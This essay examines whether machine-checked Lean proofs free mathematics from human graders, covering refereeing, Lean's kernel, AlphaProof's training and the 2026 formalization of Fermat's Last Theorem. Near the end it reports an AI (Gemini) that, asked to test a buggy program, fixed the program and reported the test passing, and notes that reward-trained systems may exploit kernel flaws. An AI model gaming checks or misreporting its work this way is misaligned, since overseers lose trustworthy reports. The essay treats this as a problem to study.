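# Whether machine-checked proofs free mathematics from the limits of human graders

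## What graders of mathematics do, and what a proof assistant checks

The human grading bottleneck is the limit that scarce, slow or insufficiently skilled human judges put on AI. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the outputs that a judge prefers, and test it by marking its answers. Outsiders believe its results when someone competent has checked them. All of this requires people to tell good work from bad, which they can't do when the output is too long to read, there is too much of it, or it is too hard for them.

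Mathematics has run into all of these limits in 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. A month earlier, Anthropic announced a computer-checkable proof, 13 million lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist whom Anthropic asked to examine the proof, writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, that his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some human work is already so difficult that few people can check it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) quotes a journal editor as saying that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can get through all the details.

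Unlike most fields, mathematics also has a possible way around the bottleneck. People or AI systems can write statements and proofs in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant then checks the proofs step by step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, whose shared library of results is called Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a proof of 17 million lines and appeared one day after the proof did. Whether proof assistants free mathematics from human graders depends on how much of a grader's work they do.

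### What a grader decides

Anyone who marks a piece of mathematics, whether an exam script or a research paper, has to judge whether each step follows from what came before (validity), whether the argument proves what somebody asked for (faithfulness), and whether the result is worth having (worth).

Mathematicians usually judge a paper by only two criteria, correctness and significance. The editors who spoke to Greiffenhagen (2024) for *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* divided their decisions this way. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University does the same in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, and adds that Lean helps only with correctness. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, for example, even though the result interests nobody.

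These lists omit faithfulness because human referees check it without noticing. A referee reads the theorem and its proof in the same language and at the same sitting, and would normally spot an author who announced one result and proved another. A proof assistant checks only the formal version and has no access to what anyone meant by it, so faithfulness becomes a separate question from validity.

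### Referees and reputations

Before proof assistants, referees checked proofs, and they still do for many papers. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals about refereeing. At the leading journals, an editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the results would matter if they were true. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. Another referee, often a younger one, starts checking correctness only if the opinion is favourable. Greiffenhagen found that journals adopted this order in the early 2000s because submissions had grown much faster than the pool of experts and checking a proof is slow.

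The referee who checks a proof usually works alone. Interviewees said the average job takes eight to ten hours, though one thought 50 hours was not unusual and another remembered doing nothing else for six weeks. Referees look for the main structure of the argument, accept the steps they could do themselves, and closely check anything that seems new or suspicious. Few read line by line. Published proofs also leave out routine steps, because their authors are writing for other experts, and the omitted steps can contain serious errors.

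Referees also check a paper less closely when its author has a good record in the area than when the author has just finished a doctorate. Editors defend this as the only way to ration referees' time. One referee whom Greiffenhagen quotes said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty". Even that may overstate what it does across the whole literature, because the sample leaned towards the better journals, and some editors suspected that lower-ranked journals do almost no checking. Mathematicians rely on later readers to catch what the referee missed, at least in papers that other people use. Referees and editors who depend this much on knowing the author have little to go on when a company posts 722 papers at once.

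Referees can also fail to finish checking a proof. The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, part text and part computer calculation. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), twelve referees worked on it for years, became exhausted and quit. The journal published the proof in full nearly eight years after submission, even though the referees had never completely certified it. The assertions they did check had held up, and they had come to believe in the approach.

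Frustrated, Hales set out to bypass the referees by having a computer check the whole proof. The project took a large international team until 2014 and about 20 person-years of work, and it produced roughly half a million lines of code for two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more significant one in the hardest estimate of the original. None of these errors invalidated the theorem. Because the team had rewritten the argument to suit the computer, the formal proof establishes the conjecture but does not show that the 1998 text is correct.

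The formal version of the conjecture is also a good specimen of the faithfulness question. It does not contain the word "density". It is the claim that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

A human has to make an easy argument to recognise Kepler's conjecture in this statement. The reader divides by r³, notices that the second term becomes c/r and tends to zero as the sphere grows, and has to know that π/√18, about 0.74, is the share of space that the grocer's pyramid fills.

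### How Lean works

van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, separates proof assistants from two kinds of software that outsiders tend to confuse with them. A computer algebra system does calculations, fast and correctly most of the time. An automated theorem prover takes a statement and hunts for a proof by itself. A proof assistant takes both a statement and a proof from its user and checks that the proof works.

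Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, in 2013 while at Microsoft. In many programming languages, every expression has a type. For example, 3 is a number and "orange" is a piece of text, so the language rejects a program that multiplies by "orange". Lean extends this to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term (an expression) of that type. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's own textbook, uses t : p to mean that t is a proof of p. Lean checks a proof by working out the term's type and testing whether it matches the statement.

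A statement and its proof are separate objects, and a statement can exist without a proof. *Notes on Lean* points out that 1 = 0 is a valid statement in Lean, although nobody can prove it. It compiles because Lean accepts a bare statement as long as it is well-formed, whether or not it is true.

A very short theorem shows the parts. If P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
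  have hp : P := h.left
  have hq : Q := h.right
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

Everything on the top line before the sign := is the statement. It names the theorem "swap", lets P and Q be any two propositions (Prop is Lean's name for the type of propositions), and assumes a proof, h, of "P and Q", which Lean writes P ∧ Q. The goal, Q ∧ P, comes after the colon. The word "by" opens the proof.

The line beginning "have hp" takes the left half of h, which is a proof of P, and names it hp. The next line does the same with the right half to get hq, a proof of Q. The last line uses And.intro, a rule that joins two proofs, in the order given, into a proof of an "and" statement. Here it is given the proof of Q and then the proof of P. The word "exact" submits the result as the answer to the goal.

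These lines are instructions called tactics. Lean runs them to build a single term, essentially `And.intro h.right h.left`. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, then checks that each step follows from the rules. Since `h` is a proof of P ∧ Q, its right half has type Q and its left half has type P. Joining them in that order gives a term of type Q ∧ P, which is the goal, so the kernel accepts it. If the last line had been `And.intro hp hq`, the term would have had type P ∧ Q, and Lean would have rejected the proof. A human reader would hardly notice the difference. Lean checks research proofs in the same way, though their terms are vastly larger.

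### Axioms, holes and the library

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms, or claims accepted without proof, each of which Lean's reference manual states in a line. The axiom propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound applies when a mathematician forms a new collection by treating certain objects as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. It makes those objects equal in the new collection. The Lean Forward lecture notes mention that the integers and the real numbers can be constructed this way. Classical.choice picks an element from any nonempty collection, without providing a way to find it. The law of excluded middle, which most mathematicians use routinely, follows from this axiom and states that every proposition is either true or false.

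Users can declare further axioms in Lean, including bad ones. In the textbook's example, a user postulates a proof of False and derives 1 = 0 from it. Lean accepts the derivation because it follows from the assumption. The command #print axioms lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check whether it uses any beyond the usual three.

The same command exposes unfinished work. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. The tutorial site Learn X in Y Minutes uses it to state the Collatz conjecture, about a procedure that halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1, in one line with "sorry" in place of the proof. Mathematicians use it to sketch a long proof and fill the holes later. Lean turns each hole into an axiom named sorryAx, which the command then lists. According to the manual's chapter on validating proofs, the blue check marks in Lean's editor still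 appear beside a theorem when an earlier result it uses has a hole, so a careful reader prints the axioms as well.

Mathlib is a library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean, so someone who needs the real numbers or a standard inequality can use the library's version instead of building it afresh. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. People review what goes in. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 60 reviewers, of whom 28 have the authority to accept contributions. The kernel checks that every proof is valid, but people still have to check that the definitions are right. Lean would accept a wrong definition of a prime number, and every theorem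 that used it would then be about something other than primes.

### Why the kernel can ignore who wrote a proof

A kernel receives only a term and a statement, so its check doesn't depend on who produced the term, how, or with what intentions. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) told an audience at Stanford, "You don't need to trust me or my automation." The tactics that assemble a proof may be full of bugs, and the language model's suggestion may have been a guess. If the resulting term has the wrong type, the kernel rejects it and only computing time is lost. Users have to trust only the kernel, which in Lean is a couple of thousand lines long. Because the kernel can also have bugs, Lean's developers offer independent checkers and a stricter tool called Comparator. In refereeing, by contrast, the author's name helps determine how closely anyone checks the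 proof.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. People at Anthropic wrote one line, the statement of the theorem. A team of agents running the company's Claude model wrote the rest in eleven days, with occasional human comments on priorities.

Lean is useful for training AI systems because it checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that learn with Lean's accept or reject as the reward, so no person has to mark their attempts. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, human graders had to read the informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, with which one model from Google and one from OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42. Seed-Prover,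 from the Chinese company ByteDance, proved five of the same six problems in Lean.

Lean's kernel also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it does not distinguish an argument that opens up a whole subject from one that checks a million cases. Mathematicians who care about the difference have to judge it themselves.

### Translating a statement and translating a proof

Most mathematics exists only in prose, and somebody has to translate it into formal language before a proof assistant can check it. Autoformalization means using AI to do this translation. It involves two tasks that succeed and fail in quite different ways.

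Translating a proof into a form that a proof assistant can check used to be the laborious part. The Kepler team needed 20 work-years to write half a million lines, while the Claude agents wrote 26 times as much in eleven days. Most errors in this kind of translation are harmless. If the AI misreads a step, either the proof fails to compile and the AI tries again, or it compiles by another route and still proves the theorem. The same holds when the AI has no paper to follow and must find the proof itself. The search may be very hard, but checking each candidate takes little work.

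The kernel cannot catch a mistake in translating a statement, however, because it has nothing to compare the statement with. Trying to prove the statement sometimes reveals the mistake. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right and compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number and the author has forgotten to exclude it. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and find out why.

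A statement that is too weak gives no such warning. The notes on auto-formalization give an example in which "every prime greater than 2 is odd" is mistranslated, in effect, as "every prime that equals 4 is odd". No prime equals 4, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A person reading the statement would easily spot the mistake, but developers now translate statements in bulk as training material. The same notes report around a million translated statements for AlphaProof and 1.64 million for another system, Goedel-Prover. At one minute per statement, a single reader working 2,000 hours a year would need almost fourteen years to go through the Goedel-Prover collection.

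## The case that machine checking removes the human grader

People who think machine checking frees mathematics from human graders reply that hardly anyone needs to do the fourteen years of reading. An AI system in training can learn from a mistranslated statement, and a mathematician who wants one particular theorem has only one statement to read. Leonardo de Moura, Thomas Hales and Brando Miranda, an AI researcher at Stanford, defend versions of this view.

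Hales, de Moura and Miranda favor machine checking for different reasons. Hales, whose own proof defeated its referees, writes that he cares about the consistency and reliability of mathematics. De Moura told a Stanford audience that mathematics thrives when nobody has to take a result on faith. Miranda started from a colleague's worry that AI models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the text, trust it and move on. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for scalable oversight, the AI field's term for supervising systems whose work people could not check unaided.

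Put together, their reasons make this argument:

1. Checking a formal proof is mechanical. It takes computing time and no mathematical judgement.
2. The check gives the same verdict whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.
3. A theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof, and a person has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.
4. So a person who understands a question can rely on an answer from a much more capable system, even if they could never follow the answer.

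Miranda's summary is "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." If this is right, people can keep accepting AI mathematics long after they can no longer follow it.

### Checking without reading

In 1908 a prize of 100,000 German marks was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* counts 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. A competent human had to find the mistake in each. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it.

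AI makes this problem worse, and more accurate AI does not obviously solve it. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, starts with a model that gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. If a proof needs 1,000 steps and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. He then grants that models will improve, and imagines one that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He still would not rely on it. He would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and checking a research paper may be nearly as hard as writing it. With human authors he can go by the quality of the exposition and the way they handle awkward cases. A hundred papers from one machine give him no such cues, so he would have to suspect all of them equally. He would much prefer a system that produced ten papers a year with formal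 proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements.

Kontorovich adds that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. That seems too strong because, as he admits, mathematicians already build on a literature with mistakes in it. The point about cues is harder to answer. Readers tolerate errors in the literature partly because they have some idea where to look for them.

Kevin Buzzard has already adopted the policy that Kontorovich recommends. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page document in which Sol, an OpenAI model, gave a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of finite group schemes, the analogous objects in algebraic geometry. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem.

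Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for a Lean version. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that four hours later his colleague told him Anthropic's Fable model had formalized all of it, in 1,076 lines. Because Lean code can run commands, Buzzard looked through the file for anything that might delete the contents of his hard drive. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it claimed a counterexample, and that the proof compiled, so he knew that the answer to Grothendieck's question was no.

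Those five minutes depended on a lot of earlier human work. Buzzard could trust the term "Hopf algebra" in the statement because it came from Mathlib, where people review the definitions. He also relied on his own knowledge of the subject to recognise the question, but he did not have to referee the 12 pages.

A proof assistant also catches slips that good mathematicians miss. The slides *Lean*, on de Moura's website, give an example from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist. Lean rejected a step in one of Tao's papers because he had assumed that n was greater than 2, but the argument needed n − 3 to be positive. The step fails when n is 3. Tao added a footnote to the published paper.

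Machine checking could matter even more for an unknown author, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then unknown to British mathematicians, wrote to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, and his career depended on Hardy taking the trouble to decipher the letter. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this with formal proofs, where a mathematician would need to understand only the technical terms in the theorem's statement. An unknown mathematician with a Lean proof would still need to interest someone in the theorem but wouldn't need anyone to vouch for it.

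Some mathematicians and companies now require a machine check before they publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that each came with a Lean proof.

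Machine checking takes little human attention, but it can take a lot of computing. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, even on the machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anyone who wants to repeat the check needs powerful hardware, but not the help of one of the few people who could follow the proof.

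### Short statements and long proofs

Miranda also uses Fermat's Last Theorem to explain why reading the statement is enough. The proof is beyond most people, but anyone who has learned some algebra can understand what it proves. With a Lean proof, a human only has to verify that the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem. Miranda acknowledges that this is not trivial, and calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all. The argument requires only that checking a translation takes much less work than checking a proof.

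The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, and its proof is 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 intermediate theorems, plus about 533,000 smaller supporting results. No person has to check that any of these means what its name suggests. If Claude had given a strange definition of a modular form, one of the central objects in the argument, the proof of the theorem would still be valid, because the final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The kernel checks that the intermediate results, as actually written, are enough to prove that statement. The Claude agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. This saved them effort, but the validity of the final proof did not depend on it.

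Fermat's Last Theorem is about as favourable a case as exists. Most research theorems involve objects that take pages to define, and a reader also has to trust or check those definitions. Buzzard could rely on Mathlib for Hopf algebras, but a theorem about something Mathlib lacks would have taken him longer.

Even without AI, people have relied on machine checking for proofs they did not fully understand. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 on the proof of a single theorem and was left with "some small lingering doubts". In 2020 he challenged the Lean community to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so and found only minor things to correct. De Moura says the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The team had to check the work of a stronger mathematician on this subject, which is roughly the position Miranda expects everyone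 to be in with AI.

Miranda would extend the argument well beyond mathematics, and thinks people might be able to express feelings, values and even love mathematically. If they can express most of what they care about this way, many problems of supervising AI reduce to asking the right question. Nothing in the record of formal proof supports this extension yet, because every success so far concerns statements that mathematicians had already made precise, and making them precise took a lot of the work.

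### A reward that no grader's skill caps

Once a model's proofs are too hard for the human judges who grade them in training, a correct proof and a persuasive wrong one earn the same reward, so training no longer favors the correct one. Hiring better judges raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Developers can instead check final answers against an answer key, but that works only for problems somebody has already solved, and a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

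A kernel isn't limited by what a human grader can follow. It applies the same rules to a proof at the edge of research as to an elementary one, and it needs no answer key. A developer can therefore give a system problems that no one on the team could solve and still reward it correctly. The limits on training are the supply of problems, the amount of computing power, and whether the system ever finds a proof to learn from. However, de Moura warns that systems trained on rewards "will exploit every shortcut", so they could learn to use a flaw in the kernel.

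### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built in 2024, was the first prominent system to show that this could work for hard problems. Newer systems have overtaken it, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) documents its design well.

The system is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The developers first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, each pairing the state of a partial proof with the tactic a person used next. After this the network could write plausible Lean, but it was not yet good at finding proofs.

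AlphaProof learns by trial and error, which takes a great many problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. The team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many versions of each, for a total of around 80 million formal statements. Some of them did not mean the same as the original, but this hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0 is still a good exercise in finding a counterexample.

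**Searching for a proof.** At any point in a proof, Lean can display what has been assumed or proved so far and what remains to be proved. In the example of P and Q, the opening display would contain the assumption P ∧ Q and the goal Q ∧ P. The network takes this display as input, proposes several tactics and estimates how far away a complete proof is. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a new display, from which the network proposes further tactics. The possibilities branch like the moves in a chess game, and a search program uses the network's estimates to decide which branches to explore. DeepMind adapted the method from AlphaZero, its program for playing chess, Go and shogi.

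AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it applies, so it scores better with shorter proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, the system must prove every part, but only the longest branch counts towards the score. For example, if one tactic splits a goal into two parts that take three and five more tactics, the score is −1 − 5 = −6, rather than the −9 it would be if all nine tactics counted. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

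A program handed out the translated problems with a budget of computing time, and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. Lean checked the attempts, so no person had to mark them. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, the network learned from it which tactics to suggest and how to judge its distance from the goal. The improved network then solved harder problems, which gave it more to learn from. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days.

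AlphaProof could learn nothing from a problem far beyond its ability, because every attempt failed and the failures all looked alike. For such problems, it generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and repeated the same cycle of search and learning on them. It could then build on what it learned from solving the easier variants.

AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes of search on one chip, and 43.7% with 12 chip-hours. Training on variants of each problem, at 500 chip-days per problem, raised this to 58.3% but took 360,000 times as much computing as the two-minute search. The gains were uneven. With variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

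DeepMind then tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the contest released them. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, spending two to three days on each, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

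People therefore still wrote the statements for the five problems, which were the only statements whose meaning mattered. They could write five carefully, but nobody could have done that for 80 million.

### Formal provers after AlphaProof

Progress since then has been fast. At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the start-up Harmonic, reached gold-medal level, and Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems. Axiom, another start-up that builds on Lean, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of a selection of older Putnam problems with its largest computing budget.

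By the 2026 olympiad, AI systems were reportedly earning perfect scores, so the contest could measure little further progress. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four leading AI systems, including one from Axiom, and that all four scored 42 out of 42. Das posted this on LinkedIn, which is weaker evidence than an official result. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes an official perfect score by a language model from the Chinese company RedNote, whose solutions went to the contest's organisers for grading.

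The success of ordinary language models weakens the version of the training argument in which a kernel's reward is the only way past the limits of human graders. If that were true, formal provers should have outperformed these models at the olympiad, and they have not. Kontorovich had already observed that about half of the systems claiming gold in 2025 worked purely in natural language, and concluded that formal verification was not strictly necessary for problems of this kind. But school contests may be a poor test of the argument, because plenty of people can mark them. The kernel's advantage should be greatest on problems where competent graders are scarce or nonexistent.

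Formal checking may also help a system while it is still looking for a proof. Anthropic says that Claude has formalized many of its recent new results while finding them, and that it appears to use the unfinished Lean code to test whether it is on the right track, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

Testing has changed in the same way as training. Lean has a public leaderboard for AI systems that formalize mathematics. The leaderboard accepts any solution that is correct and passes Comparator, and nobody marks the solutions for readability or style.

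### The falling cost of formalization

Until recently, the obvious objection to machine checking was that it was impractical for almost everyone. In September 2025 Kontorovich complained that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. He thought that ordinary mathematics and formal libraries were both growing exponentially, but that mathematics was growing faster, so formalization would never catch up unless AI could do it.

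Within a year, AI became able to formalize large amounts of mathematics, and Hales lists the milestones. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, using an AI system that still needed human guidance when it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban announced 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook, after two weeks of work. By May a group at Meta had formalized much of 26 textbooks.

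In the same month, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Less than a week after Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalized the counterexample, the company Logical Intelligence sent him a Lean version. It assumed one deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. In Buzzard's view, formalizing this theorem had seemed like a fantasy as recently as 2025. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had formalized it by guiding the Sol model, with no assumptions beyond the usual axioms.

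Fermat's Last Theorem followed in August. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University designed. The platform maps every theorem the project needs and how the theorems depend on one another. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, so dozens of them could work at once without remembering the whole argument. Ordinary-language descriptions of each theorem let them find and reuse one another's results.

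On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Humans contributed remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also built on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's Fermat project and one other project. Afterwards, Comparator confirmed that their statement matched Mathlib's version of the theorem, and a second independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof.

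Buzzard says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing from the result about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was true. He finds the result exciting because if AI can formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, it should soon be able to formalize new research as it appears. Referees would have less to do, and papers that rely on facts "known to the experts" would have to state exactly what they assume.

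People often quote the figures for these projects side by side, but they measure different things:

| Project | Time | What the time measures | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (2014) | about 20 years | human labour, added up across the team | about 500,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (March 2026) | about a week | calendar time since the same company announced the 8-dimensional case | about 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
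| Erdős counterexample (June 2026) | three weeks | calendar time for an AI model that one person steered | 1.2 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | 11 days | calendar time for dozens of AI agents in parallel | 13 million |

The 20 years for Kepler and the 11 days for Fermat measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a speed-up. The Kepler figure counts hours of human work, and the Fermat run used very few of those. The Fermat figure is calendar time, which would have been longer with fewer agents. If there were 30 agents, for example, they did 330 agent-days of work, or nearly a year's work for one agent.

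Lines of code are an even worse measure of effort or difficulty. Pruning removed three fifths of Math Inc.'s proof about sphere packing, which extends Kepler's question about stacking balls to 24 dimensions, and the shorter version still proved the same theorem. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are boilerplate that software generated. The Kepler team also wrote in formal languages other than Lean, so its line counts are not directly comparable with those of Lean proofs.

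Tao's report of June 2026 is useful because it compares the same kind of task before and after AI began doing it. He runs a project to put the laborious numerical estimates of analytic number theory into Lean. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, he wrote that AI was now finishing almost every task he posted within hours. A few weeks earlier, such tasks had taken weeks for volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory. These too are calendar times, and the weeks include waiting for a volunteer to claim the task, so AI saved less actual work than the comparison suggests. The AI's proofs also ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and Tao found that reading and organising them had become the bottleneck.

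There is less information about money. Buzzard received £1 million over five years for his own Fermat project, and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, which alone would cost £1 million at about £167 per million tokens. The full cost would also include the text that the agents read, the computers that ran Lean and the salaries of the people who built the tools. The two projects also had different goals. Buzzard had promised to reduce the theorem only to results known in the 1980s, but also to add to Mathlib and produce a document in which people could explore the modern proof.

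People without a laboratory's budget can already complete smaller projects. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

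## The case that people must still judge meaning and understanding

Formalization now takes little enough effort that effort is no longer a good reason to doubt machine checking. Two other objections remain. The first is that a kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but only a person can check that the statement says what somebody meant. The second is that mathematicians want understanding, which a certificate of truth doesn't give them. The two objections are independent, and neither requires hostility to proof assistants. Kevin Buzzard, who presses the first, has run a large Lean project.

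### A false statement that compiles

Buzzard's first question about any AI-generated proof, in Xena's post on what "checked in Lean" means, is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude 0. Lightly rewritten, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line names the statement after Fermat. The second is the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is what Fermat claimed if the natural numbers start at 1. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, so the statement has infinitely many counterexamples, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

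An author who got stuck trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed could repair the statement by adding the conditions a < c and b < c. These exclude every solution containing a zero without excluding any in positive numbers. But if the author types the first condition backwards, as c < a, then aⁿ is already bigger than cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ, and Lean will accept a proof a few lines long. The file will still have Fermat's name in it, so someone who checks only that it compiles will think it proves what Andrew Wiles proved.

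Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the mistake in his version. He says it is "typically (but not always)" easy for such a reader to check whether the two statements match.

In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) describes a theorem whose statement was honest but easy to misread. He had sent a journal a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, and advised him to formalize the argument with AI coding agents. He did, and Lean accepted a theorem that used only the three standard axioms. But the theorem showed only that no such square exists if a further claim is true, and Fukui's manuscript did not prove that claim.

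Fukui had relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but he needed them never to take square values. The first condition does not guarantee the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Lean's command for listing axioms does not reveal the gap, because the missing claim is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement. Lean helped by making Fukui write the claim down, but he still had to read the statement to know that he had failed.

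AI systems can produce careless formal work of this kind in bulk. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that formal work can be sloppy. The post describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate bug. Gemini wrote the test, but it also fixed the program, ran the test on the fixed version and reported that it passed. An AI asked to prove something about complicated software can similarly prove a theorem about a simpler program instead.

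The post also challenges the premise that statements are much shorter than proofs. A theorem about the software that controls a nuclear reactor may have to describe the compiler, the chip and how temperatures change. With enough such detail, reading the statement becomes a "new (and perhaps equally difficult) code review problem". This is a serious difficulty for Brando Miranda's hope of extending machine checking beyond mathematics. It affects mathematics much less, because a statement about prime numbers doesn't have to describe any hardware. Even for software, the post favors formal proof, and it calls for more work on helping people write and test statements. One commenter already writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are at least the commenter's own.

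### Comparing a statement with an intention

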